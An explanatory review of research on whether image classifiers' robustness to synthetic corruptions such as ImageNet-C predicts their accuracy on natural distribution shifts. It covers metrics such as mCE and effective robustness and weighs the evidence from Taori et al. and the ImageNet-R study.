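# Does robustness to synthetic image corruptions predict robustness to natural distribution shifts?

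## Synthetic corruptions, natural shifts and how robustness is scored

An image classifier names the object in a picture, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Researchers train it on labelled photographs and then test it on other photographs from the same source. The share of test photographs it labels correctly is its standard accuracy. Outside the laboratory, pictures come from other cameras, rooms and countries, and some are drawings. Such a difference between the training and test images is called a distribution shift, and it tends to lower a classifier's accuracy.

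Measuring the loss requires correctly labeled test images of the new kind, which are expensive. To collect 10,000 new test photographs for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) had at least ten paid workers look at every candidate, then checked the result by hand to remove mistakes. Damaged copies of old photographs cost almost nothing by comparison, because a few lines of code can add noise or blur and the original label carries over.

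If classifiers that handle synthetic corruptions well also handle new kinds of real images well, a laboratory can test robustness by downloading a set of corrupted images instead of collecting new photographs. If they do not, the laboratory may spend years improving a score that has little bearing on how its models perform in use. Answering the question requires test sets of both kinds and a score that separates robustness from overall accuracy.

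### ImageNet and ImageNet-C

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classes include lighthouses, strawberries and radiators, and some are as similar as the Norwich terrier and the Norfolk terrier. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which most papers use as the test set. Its makers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for each class and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed it. They asked for photographs, not paintings or drawings, and two later test sets deliberately reverse this instruction.

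Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned the validation set into ImageNet-C by running its images through 15 synthetic corruptions. These fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

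Each corruption comes at five severity levels, from barely visible to strong enough to ruin the image, giving 75 versions of the validation set and about 3.75 million test images. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption within each level, so that no two images have the same fog, for example.

The synthetic corruptions are meant to approximate damage that occurs in the world: Gaussian noise for low light, motion blur for a moving camera, impulse noise for bit errors. They are used to measure average-case performance, the probability that a classifier still labels an image correctly after a typical corruption. Adversarial robustness is instead worst-case performance, measured after an attacker computes the small change that does the most harm to one particular classifier.

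The benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles corruptions it has not seen, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask researchers who do it to disclose it. They supply four other corruptions (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation) for use during development.

Corruptions differ in difficulty, and fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does. To put them on a common scale, ImageNet-C's score divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the use of deep learning in image recognition. Write $E_{s,c}^{f}$ for the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is then

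$$CE_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, usually multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. A ResNet-50, the workhorse network of this literature, scores 76.7. That is a ratio, and it does not mean that the network gets 76.7 percent of corrupted images wrong. The parts of the average vary a good deal: the ResNet-50 makes 57 percent as many errors as AlexNet on brightened images and 89 percent as many on images behind simulated frosted glass.

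Some papers, such as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), report the plain average error over all corruptions alongside mCE. The two can rank models differently because mCE divides the error on each corruption by AlexNet's, which gives more weight to errors on corruptions that AlexNet handled fairly well. That paper also notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines to corrupt images, so small differences between published scores deserve little trust.

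File format is one source of such differences. ImageNet-C consists of lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) therefore tested most corruptions twice, once using the published files and once applying the corruption in memory without compression.

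A bigger problem with mCE is that a model that does better on clean images will usually do better on corrupted ones too, whether or not it tolerates corruption any better. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative mCE, which replaces each error rate in the formula with the increase in error over clean images. The ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. It makes far fewer errors on corrupted images, but it starts from 23.9 percent error on clean ones, against AlexNet's 43.5, and corruption raises its error a little more. A DenseNet-121, a network from about the same time, has a higher clean error than the ResNet-50 (25.6 percent) but a lower mCE (73.4) and a much lower relative mCE (92.8). Which of these networks is the most robust depends on the score, and the same problem arises with natural images.

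### The natural test sets

Taori and colleagues call a shift natural if the test set relies only on unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness. Under this definition, blur is natural if the photographer's hand shook and synthetic if software added it to a sharp photograph. They restrict their main comparison to natural test sets whose labels people have checked thoroughly, reasoning that an ideal classifier would then do about as well on the new test set as on the old one.

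**ImageNetV2** is the mildest of these shifts by design. Recht and colleagues repeated ImageNet's collection process as closely as they could, using Flickr photographs from a similar period and nearly the same instructions to workers, and drew ten images per class. Classifiers still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, though a statistical bias in the selection may account for part of the drop. The set's three versions differ in the share of workers who had picked each image. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the version closest to the original but rose by 2.1 on the version with the most widely chosen images. The sampling rule alone can therefore make the new set harder or easier than the original.

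**ObjectNet** is a much larger shift. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had crowd workers photograph everyday objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. The dataset contains 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet, and its licence forbids researchers to tune models on it. The paper's abstract reports a performance drop of 40 to 45 percent.

Part of that drop comes from cluttered scenes rather than odd angles. Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, pointed out that ObjectNet scenes often contain several objects, while ImageNet pictures mostly have one. He drew a box around the labelled object and ran the classifiers on the box alone. Accuracy rose by 10 to 15 percent over the published figures, and by 20 to 30 percent when he ran both conditions with his own code. But a large gap remained.

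**ImageNet-R** contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, a type of image that the ImageNet instructions excluded. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected them mainly by searching Flickr for terms such as "origami", "tattoo", "embroidery" and "plush object". Crowd workers filtered the results, and graduate students then checked them. The objects roughly keep their shape, but their texture and fine detail change completely.

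**ImageNet-Sketch** contains only sketches and covers the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet. Sketches have little surface texture and often no background, so a classifier has to rely largely on outlines.

**ImageNet-A** contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, drawn from labelled images in 200 ImageNet classes on Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, the nature site iNaturalist and elsewhere. The images are unmodified, so the shift counts as natural, but they were selected for being hard for one particular network. This selection affects the scores. In tests by Taori and colleagues, models less accurate than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

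The **video-frame sets**, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, pair a labelled "anchor" frame from each video with neighbouring frames that look almost the same to a person. Researchers can score the anchor frames alone, as another set of unfamiliar photographs. They can also test up to 20 neighbouring frames for each anchor and count the whole group as an error if the classifier gets any of them wrong, which measures how steady its answers are under tiny natural changes. The sets are small, with 1,109 and 2,530 anchor frames respectively, and they use 30 and 24 broad categories instead of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

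### Accuracy drop, effective robustness and relative robustness

Let $acc_1(f)$ be the standard accuracy of model $f$ and $acc_2(f)$ its accuracy on a shifted test set. If the shifted set covers only some ImageNet classes, as ObjectNet and ImageNet-A do, $acc_1$ must be measured on those same classes for the comparison to be meaningful.

The obvious way to compare two models is by $acc_2$ alone. Taori and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong. Model A scores 80 percent on the standard test set and 75 on the shifted one. Model B scores 90 and 76. B wins on the shifted images by a single point, but it has lost 14 points on the way there and A has lost only 5. They would call A the more robust model, even though B is the better one to deploy on either test set. The quantity behind that judgement is the accuracy drop, which some authors call residual robustness:

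$$\text{accuracy drop}(f) = acc_1(f) - acc_2(f)$$

The relative mCE of ImageNet-C belongs with this measure, since it too starts from the loss between clean and shifted images.

The accuracy drop is also a flawed measure of robustness. A model that guesses at random has no drop, and the drop varies with standard accuracy for reasons unrelated to robustness methods. On ImageNetV2, for example, more accurate models lose somewhat less. Judging whether a model's drop is small therefore requires comparing it with the drop expected from an ordinary model with the same accuracy on the standard test.

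Effective robustness supplies that expectation. Taori and colleagues define it as

$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f))$$

where the baseline $\beta$ converts a standard accuracy into the shifted accuracy that a standard model would reach. A standard model here is one that its makers trained on ImageNet alone, with no method meant to make it robust. Taori and colleagues had 78 of them, from AlexNet to the EfficientNets of 2019. They plotted each one's accuracy on the two test sets and fitted a straight line through the points. A model above the line has positive effective robustness.

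They fitted the line to logit-transformed accuracies instead of raw percentages because this gave the best linear fits in practice. For an accuracy $p$, written as a fraction, $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\left(p/(1-p)\right)$. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where a single point matters more. For example, going from 95 to 96 percent removes a fifth of the remaining errors, while going from 50 to 51 percent removes only a fiftieth.

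A calculation with invented numbers shows how the baseline works. Suppose the fitted line for some shift is

$$\text{logit}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = 0.9 \cdot \text{logit}(\text{standard accuracy}) - 0.5$$

and a model has a standard accuracy of 76 percent. The logit of 0.76 is 1.153. Multiply by 0.9 and subtract 0.5, and the result is 0.537. Turning that back into an accuracy with $1/(1+e^{-0.537})$ gives 0.631, so the line predicts 63.1 percent. If the model in fact scores 65 percent on the shifted set, its effective robustness is 1.9 points. The same invented line also separates models A and B. It predicts 67.9 percent for A and 81.4 for B, which puts A about 7 points above expectation and B more than 5 below.

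The line often fits the real test sets very well. On ImageNetV2 the fit has an $r^2$ of 1.00 after rounding, so standard accuracy accounts for practically all the variation among standard models. The $r^2$ is 0.95 for both ObjectNet and the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 for YTBB-Robust, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly. A single line does not fit ImageNet-A well, so Taori and colleagues fit separate pieces on either side of the ResNet-50.

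Recht and colleagues had already found the pattern on ImageNetV2. In raw percentages their line is $acc_2 = 1.11 \cdot acc_1 - 20.2$. A ResNet-152 at 78.3 percent should therefore score about 66.7 on the new images, and it scored 67.0. They also offered a toy model of why the points might line up, with a warning not to take it as the true explanation. Give every image a difficulty $d$, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and every classifier a single skill $s$. Let the classifier succeed with probability $\Phi(s-d)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its accuracy on the whole test set is then

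$$acc = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying $\Phi^{-1}$, which behaves much like the logit, to the accuracies makes accuracy on one test set a linear function of accuracy on any other. Harder images lower the line, and a wider spread of difficulty reduces its slope. A model with positive effective robustness does better on the shifted images than a single measure of skill can explain.

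Effective robustness can mislead too if one reads it alone. Researchers usually obtain a robust model by applying a robustness intervention, some change to the training, data or architecture, to a model they already have. The intervention may cost accuracy everywhere and still lift the model above the line, because the line expects less of a weaker model. Taori and colleagues therefore pair effective robustness with relative robustness, which compares the altered model $f'$ with the model $f$ it came from:

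$$\tau(f') = acc_2(f') - acc_2(f)$$

The table continues the invented example, starting from a model that sits exactly on the line. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Invented case | Standard accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Accuracy drop | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 76.0 | 63.1 | 12.9 | 0.0 | n/a |
| Intervention that costs accuracy | 70.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 | +3.5 | −3.1 |
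| Change that only makes the model more accurate | 81.0 | 69.1 | 11.9 | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| Intervention that helps | 76.0 | 65.0 | 11.0 | +1.9 | +1.9 |

Of the four interventions, the one that lowers accuracy has the smallest drop between the two test sets and the highest effective robustness, but nobody should use it because it labels fewer images correctly on both. The change that only makes the model more accurate is well worth having, though it improves robustness no more than standard accuracy predicts. Taori and colleagues consider an intervention useful only if its effective and relative robustness are both above zero.

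An effective robustness of half a point on ImageNetV2 could easily be noise. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 test images, the 95 percent confidence interval on an accuracy extends up to one point either way. With the 1,109 anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the margin can reach about three points.

The most accurate standard model that Taori and colleagues tested, an EfficientNet, reached 84.7 percent on ImageNet, so their 2020 baseline is also an extrapolation above that accuracy. Anyone measuring the effective robustness of a stronger classifier from 2025 or 2026 should first refit the line on newer standard models.

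Researchers mostly compare the two kinds of robustness across many models using the Pearson correlation coefficient, $r$, which measures how closely the points on a scatter plot follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to +1 (a perfect rising line). Each point is one model, with its effective robustness to a synthetic shift on one axis and to a natural shift on the other. Taori and colleagues exclude the standard models from the calculation because those models define the baseline and scatter around zero on both axes.

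## The case that corruption robustness does not carry over

The strongest evidence against using corruptions as a stand-in for new photographs comes from Taori and colleagues. They collected models intended to be robust, measured how far each one beat the standard line on corrupted images, and found that the same models mostly did not beat it on unmodified images from other sources. On this view, a laboratory that improves its model's corruption score learns very little about how the model will handle new photographs.

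Both sides accept that more accurate models tend to do better under synthetic corruptions and natural shifts alike. The case against carry-over is that if you already know a model's standard accuracy, its corruption score adds little to a prediction of how it will do under natural shifts, at least for the interventions and natural test sets of 2020.

### The test of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions. By their count, the study was 100 times larger than earlier ones. The baseline was 78 standard models. Another 86 had a robustness intervention, such as a modified architecture, data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures) or adversarial training (training on images deliberately altered to cause errors). A further 30 were trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet training set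 contains. These published counts add up to 194, which is ten fewer than the stated total.

Most of the 213 conditions are corruptions at different severities. Only 20 of the 38 corruptions are distinct, because 18 appear twice, with and without JPEG compression. The 20 are the 19 that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied and a conversion to greyscale. The other synthetic conditions are four adversarial attacks and a version of ImageNet repainted in various artistic styles.

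Each model outside the baseline group has one effective robustness value averaged over all corruptions and a separate value for each natural shift. If corruption robustness carried over, models far above the line for corruptions would also be above the lines for natural shifts.

The baseline fits closely on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet ($r^2$ of 1.00 and 0.95), so a standard model's ImageNet accuracy already predicts its accuracy on new photographs quite well, and a corruption score can add little. Corruption tests are useful as a proxy only if they improve on that prediction for models with an intervention.

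### How closely the two kinds of robustness go together

The table gives the correlations that Taori and colleagues report between synthetic and natural effective robustness.

| Natural test set | Correlation with robustness to corruptions | Correlation with robustness to adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
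| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

Squaring the correlations shows that, in a linear fit, corruption robustness accounts for about 6 percent of the variation between these models on ImageNetV2 and practically none on ObjectNet. With roughly 120 models, the ImageNetV2 correlation of 0.24 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.40. The real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are closely related, such as versions of the same ResNet-50 trained with different tricks, and so are not independent.

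Sampling noise also pulls correlations towards zero, and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is a small quantity measured on only 10,000 images. If a third of its variance between models were sampling noise, the corrected correlation would be $0.24/\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.29$, which is still weak. No plausible correction of this kind would make ObjectNet's correlation of −0.01 useful for prediction.

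Corruption robustness accounts for about 37 percent of the variation on the anchor frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 27 percent on those of YTBB-Robust. Taori and colleagues describe the correlations on all four test sets as weak, but they concede that the two video correlations are significant and worth exploring. The correlation on ImageNet-A is 0.02, but their full table gives correlations of 0.65 and 0.52 for the stricter video test, in which a classifier must get every neighbouring frame right. Those two numbers are hard to reconcile with their remark that corruption robustness and this test are largely uncorrelated.

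Some of the video gains also appear in direct experiments. On the YTBB-Robust anchor frames, a ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images gained 5.4 points of effective robustness and 6.3 points of relative robustness. One trained on images with Gaussian noise gained 3.6 and 4.0 points. With 2,530 anchor frames, the margin of error on an accuracy is at most about two points, so the larger gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Both models meet the criterion for a useful intervention on this dataset, but the same training did not help consistently on the other natural datasets.

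A correlation across models also does not mean that training on a corruption will improve robustness to natural shifts. Taori and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on images with altered colour saturation. Its accuracy then fell by only 1 percent under saturation changes, compared with 12 percent for a baseline model. Under the natural shift in video, its accuracy still fell by 18 percent, compared with 19 percent for the baseline.

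Robustness to one corruption often fails to carry over even to other corruptions. ResNet-50s trained on one corruption or a few mostly became robust only to those, with some exceptions. This makes it less surprising that such training does little to improve accuracy on ObjectNet, whose photos are uncorrupted but show objects in unusual positions and rooms.

### A ResNet-50 with and without augmentation

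The full list of models shows how individual interventions performed. AugMix is a data augmentation method that blends several randomly altered copies of a picture. DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced along with ImageNet-R, distorts the weights and activations of an image-to-image network and then passes pictures through it to produce odd-looking but recognisable copies. The table shows Taori and colleagues' results for five versions of the ResNet-50. The first two columns of figures are percentages, and the last is in percentage points.

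| ResNet-50 version | Standard accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.77 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.53 |
| Trained on four ImageNet-C corruptions | 72.7 | 51.8 | +0.05 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 53.9 | +0.73 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.08 |

DeepAugment with AugMix raises accuracy on corrupted images by 16.7 percentage points over the plain network, a very large improvement for a corruption benchmark, with almost no loss of standard accuracy. It raises effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by 0.69 points. DeepAugment alone raises corruption accuracy by less, 12.3 points, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by more, 1.50 points. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment therefore improves corruption accuracy by 4.4 points and lowers effective robustness by 0.81, so anyone choosing between the two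 by corruption accuracy would pick the one that has lower effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

Whether these small changes mean anything is doubtful. Two versions of a ResNet-50 agree on most images, so the difference between their scores depends on the images that exactly one of them gets right. If those make up 15 percent of ImageNetV2 (an assumed figure), the 95 percent margin on the difference in accuracy is

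$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.008$$

or about 0.8 points. The 0.69 points of the combined method fall inside that margin. DeepAugment's 1.50 points fall outside it.

Effective robustness also varies between training runs. The list contains several plain ResNet-50s from separate sources, and four of them have effective robustness of −0.77, −0.56, −0.36 and +0.31 on ImageNetV2, though all four score about 42 percent on corruptions. Effective robustness can therefore differ by more than a point without any robustness intervention. The plain network in the table is the lowest of the four, which makes the models in the rows below it look better by comparison. DeepAugment with AugMix falls within the range of the four plain networks. DeepAugment alone is 0.42 points above the highest of them, so it may have a small real effect, though one model is weak evidence. Taori and colleagues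 conclude that DeepAugment provides no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

The ImageNetV2 figures are too noisy to rank these interventions. The noise weakens the general argument less, because the gains of 9 to 17 points on corruptions are far too large to be chance, and gains of similar size on ImageNetV2 would have been easy to see.

AugMix also raises this network's standard accuracy by 1.4 points. Recht and colleagues found a slope of 1.11 between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy, so this increase alone should add about 1.6 points on ImageNetV2, several times the 0.24 points from the change in effective robustness. Someone deploying the model benefits either way, but most of the gain could be predicted from its standard ImageNet accuracy.

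Much stronger networks show the same mismatch. An EfficientNet trained with AdvProp, a method that adds adversarial examples to the training images, has the highest listed corruption accuracy, at 71.9 percent. A ResNeXt-101 trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached 65.5 percent. Both have a standard accuracy of about 85.4 percent. On ImageNetV2, the EfficientNet's effective robustness is 0.51 and the ResNeXt's is 1.26. That gap is close to the noise, but there is no sign that the EfficientNet's advantage on corruptions carries over to the new photographs.

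### More training data helped, unevenly

Training on larger and more varied datasets, as with the ResNeXt, was the only intervention that Taori and colleagues found to improve robustness on several natural shifts. The gains on ImageNetV2 were small. Several models trained on Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points. The highest effective robustness among the more accurate models was 2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000.

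The most accurate model in the collection was NoisyStudent, an EfficientNet that used JFT-300M, an internal Google dataset of 300 million images. It was trained by self-training, in which one model labels images and another learns from those labels. Although NoisyStudent used hundreds of times as many training images as ImageNet contains, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 points to 7.5, an effective robustness of 1.1 points.

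By contrast, a ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M, the same source of data, had an effective robustness of −0.23, so it gained nothing over the standard line. The two kinds of robustness also differ when the large-data models are compared with ordinary ones of the same depth, as the next table shows. Its columns use the same units as the table above.

| Model and training data | Standard accuracy | Average accuracy on corruptions | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
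|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ordinary ImageNet | 78.3 | 47.8 | +0.27 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2 | 47.3 | +2.09 |
| ResNet-101, ordinary ImageNet | 77.4 | 46.1 | +0.01 |
| ResNet-101, JFT-300M | 79.2 | 53.5 | −0.23 |

The ResNet-152 trained on more classes is well above the trend line for natural shifts but no better on corrupted images than the ordinary version. The ResNet-101 trained with JFT-300M is 7.4 points better on corruptions but no better than expected on ImageNetV2. These are single models from different laboratories whose training will have differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data, but it does show that either kind of improvement can occur without the other.

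Training on other large datasets did not help either. Five Big Transfer models were trained first on the full ImageNet collection of about 21,800 classes and then on the usual 1,000. All five had negative effective robustness on ImageNetV2, from −0.31 to −1.35.

Taori and colleagues tested what makes extra data useful by training models on less of it. They used a half, a quarter and so on down to a thirty-second of the ImageNet images, and separately 500, 250 and 125 of the classes. Accuracy changed, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not. More images of the same kind therefore seem to raise accuracy on ImageNetV2 only as much as the gain in standard accuracy predicts. They caution that all their subsets were smaller than ImageNet, and that extra data may improve effective robustness only once a dataset is large enough for standard accuracy to be close to its ceiling. Later experiments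 with much larger collections of web images bear directly on that possibility.

### Objections and limits

The paper by Taori and colleagues appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which published the reviews. One reviewer called it a landmark study, but the others were less enthusiastic. Even the reviewer who praised it disliked the prominence of ImageNetV2, because Engstrom and colleagues had just attributed most of the accuracy drop on that dataset to subtle effects of how Recht and colleagues had selected the images. The reviewer softened this criticism after Taori and colleagues pointed to a study of human accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but still wanted ObjectNet as the main example.

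That change would strengthen the argument, because the correlation on ObjectNet is −0.01. If selection bias makes the new images harder for every model to a similar degree, it lowers both the models' accuracy and the fitted line, so it should have little influence on effective robustness.

A reviewer also doubted that the baseline, a straight line on logit-transformed accuracies, was the best way to control for standard accuracy. The line had already failed on ImageNet-A, and it was unclear what to do with future test sets that it does not fit. The choice of baseline hardly matters on ImageNetV2, where any sensible curve would pass through almost the same points. It matters more on YTBB-Robust, where the standard models scatter more widely around the line and a different baseline could noticeably raise or lower the 0.52.

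One reviewer thought ImageNet was too narrow because its careful curation limits the natural variation in its images. Taori and colleagues mention that Belinkov and Bisk also found limited transfer between artificial and natural one-word substitutions in text. That is some reason to think the result is not specific to ImageNet, though language errors differ greatly from blurred photographs.

The study's choice of natural shifts is a more serious problem. The reviewer who praised the study noted that its test sets cover only some of the shifts that occur in practice and omit, for example, photographs taken at night or in bad weather. ImageNet-C's snow, frost and fog corruptions are meant to imitate bad weather. The study can show that robustness to simulated fog does not help a classifier recognise a chair lying on its side in a bathroom, but it has no test set devoted to real fog, so it leaves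 open whether that robustness helps there.

Taori and colleagues accept much of this. They write that they chose widely used shifts, that other shifts would remain a concern even if these were solved, and that they did not test shifts between demographic groups. They also warn against using their results as a reason to stop work on corruptions, which can matter for their own sake. Their main figures average over many corruptions, but they found that some single corruptions predict natural shifts better than the average does. In their reanalysis of ImageNet-R, they found a much closer link between corruption robustness and natural robustness among one group of interventions. A reviewer asked them to explain the fairly strong correlations for video, but they left this to future work in the published paper.

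### A separate check, and newer models

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues reached similar conclusions at about the same time in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). They mainly studied how training set size, model size and image preprocessing affect performance on new kinds of images and new tasks. They compared 39 models on 23 robustness measures and found that results on test sets derived from ImageNet add little information beyond ImageNet accuracy.

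An analysis in the appendix by Djolonga and colleagues qualifies this. After removing the part of each score that ImageNet accuracy explains, they found that the measures still shared about one dimension of variation. If robustness on each test set were an entirely separate skill, the measures should have had nothing left in common. Some general robustness beyond accuracy may therefore exist, even if it is small. The shared variation could also reflect training data, which differed across the models and which Taori and colleagues had found to help on several natural shifts.

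The two studies used the same natural shifts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent studies would be. But they used different models and statistical methods, so the result does not depend on how Taori and colleagues drew their baseline. One of the NeurIPS reviewers also cited Djolonga and colleagues' finding that ObjectNet is the test set least correlated with the others, which is consistent with ObjectNet's correlation of −0.01 with corruption robustness.

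Both studies used classifiers that existed by 2020, so their correlations don't cover those from 2025 and 2026. Repeating the main comparison would take relatively little work, because Taori and colleagues released their code and data, and adding a model takes a few lines. A useful repetition would need many recent models with robustness interventions, and should report models trained on ImageNet alone separately from those trained on web-scale data. Pooling the two groups, as the 2020 correlations do, can hide a link that holds within one of them.

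## The case that it carries over to changes of texture and blur

In the paper that introduced ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues dispute the case against carry-over, arguing that their results contradict an early version of the study by Taori and colleagues. Training methods that raised accuracy on ImageNet-C also raised it on artistic renditions and on photographs that were blurred when taken. They call this "a resounding validation of using synthetic benchmarks to measure model robustness". The early version of the Taori study, from late 2019, had natural-shift results only for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust.

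Their argument is strongest for natural shifts that mainly affect texture and fine detail. Noise, blur and compression damage these too, without changing the object, its pose or its surroundings. A plush lobster has roughly the outline of a real lobster but the wrong surface, and a photograph taken with an unsteady hand loses fine detail. A network that can recognize objects despite damaged detail should do better on both. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet are poor tests of that benefit because neither systematically changes texture or sharpness.

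### How AugMix and DeepAugment alter training images

Testing this claim requires training methods that make a network robust to corruptions beyond those it saw in training.

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, start from simple operations such as rotating a picture, shifting it sideways or posterising it (cutting the number of colour levels). For each training picture $x$, the program makes three altered copies, each with a chain of one to three randomly chosen operations. It then averages the copies with random weights and blends the average with the original:

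$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

Here $c_i$ is a chain of operations, the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. If $m$ is 0.4 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original makes up 40 percent of the result and the copies make up 30, 18 and 12 percent. Blending keeps the picture recognisable, whereas a single long chain of operations would give just as much variety but soon ruin the image.

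AugMix also changes what the network learns from these pictures. The program makes two blended versions of each original, and the network assigns class probabilities to all three: $p$ for the original, $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the blends. With $y$ as the correct label, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(p, y) + \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{3}\Big(KL[p\,\|\,M] + KL[p_1\,\|\,M] + KL[p_2\,\|\,M]\Big), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{3}(p + p_1 + p_2)$$

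The first term is the ordinary penalty for misclassifying the original. $KL$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the second term is zero when the network predicts the same probabilities for all three versions and grows as the predictions diverge. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

DeepAugment distorts pictures in a less predictable way. Hendrycks and colleagues took two existing image-to-image networks, one that compresses pictures and one that sharpens low-resolution ones. They passed the training set through each network while altering it, for example by setting some of its weights to zero, flipping their signs or transposing them. Their sample code picks a new set of distortions about once every 20 images. This produces two distorted copies of the training set, and the classifier trains on both copies and the clean pictures.

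DeepAugment works about as well on ImageNet-R without its two image-to-image networks. A variant called Noise2Net instead distorts the images with small, untrained networks that have random weights. A ResNet-50 trained on those images misclassified 57.6 percent of ImageNet-R, compared with 57.8 percent for the original DeepAugment. The benefit therefore seems to come from the variety of the distortions.

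Hendrycks and colleagues describe both methods as disjoint from ImageNet-C's corruptions. For AugMix, they removed every operation that overlaps with the benchmark, including changes of contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and used no noise or blur. DeepAugment does not deliberately apply any of the 15 corruptions, though its distorted networks could still produce images that happen to resemble them.

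### Renditions

The table gives results for seven versions of the ResNet-50. Speckle noise is one of the corruptions that ImageNet-C sets aside for development, and style transfer repaints training images in the style of various artworks. The last row shows a network with no special augmentation that was pretrained on the full ImageNet collection, which has about ten times as many labelled images as the standard training set. The last two columns give error rates in percent on the same 200 classes.

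| ResNet-50 version | mCE on ImageNet-C | Error on ordinary ImageNet photographs | Error on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.7 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| Speckle noise | 68.3 | 8.1 | 62.1 |
| Style transfer | 69.3 | 8.9 | 58.5 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 53.6 | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| Full ImageNet collection | 65.8 | 7.0 | 62.8 |

DeepAugment with AugMix cuts the error on renditions by 10.7 points but barely changes the error on ordinary photographs, which is 8.0 percent with the two methods and 7.9 percent without them. Better standard accuracy therefore cannot explain the gain. Chance cannot explain it either, because with 30,000 test images the margin of error on each rendition figure is at most about 0.6 points. On ImageNetV2, the same pair of methods changed effective robustness by less than a point.

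Among the plain network and its five augmented versions, those with a lower mCE mostly have a lower error on renditions. The correlation is 0.93, though six closely related networks are a small sample. Style transfer is the exception. It does better on renditions than its mCE would suggest, perhaps because repainted photographs look like art.

The last row is an exception. Training on the full ImageNet collection lowered the mCE by 10.9 points, almost as much as AugMix did (11.4), but it lowered the error on renditions by only 1.1 points, compared with 5.0 for AugMix. Adding self-attention, a component that lets a network relate distant parts of an image, similarly lowered the mCE by 6.7 points but the error on renditions by only 0.7. So two networks with nearly the same corruption score can differ considerably on renditions, depending on which method produced that score.

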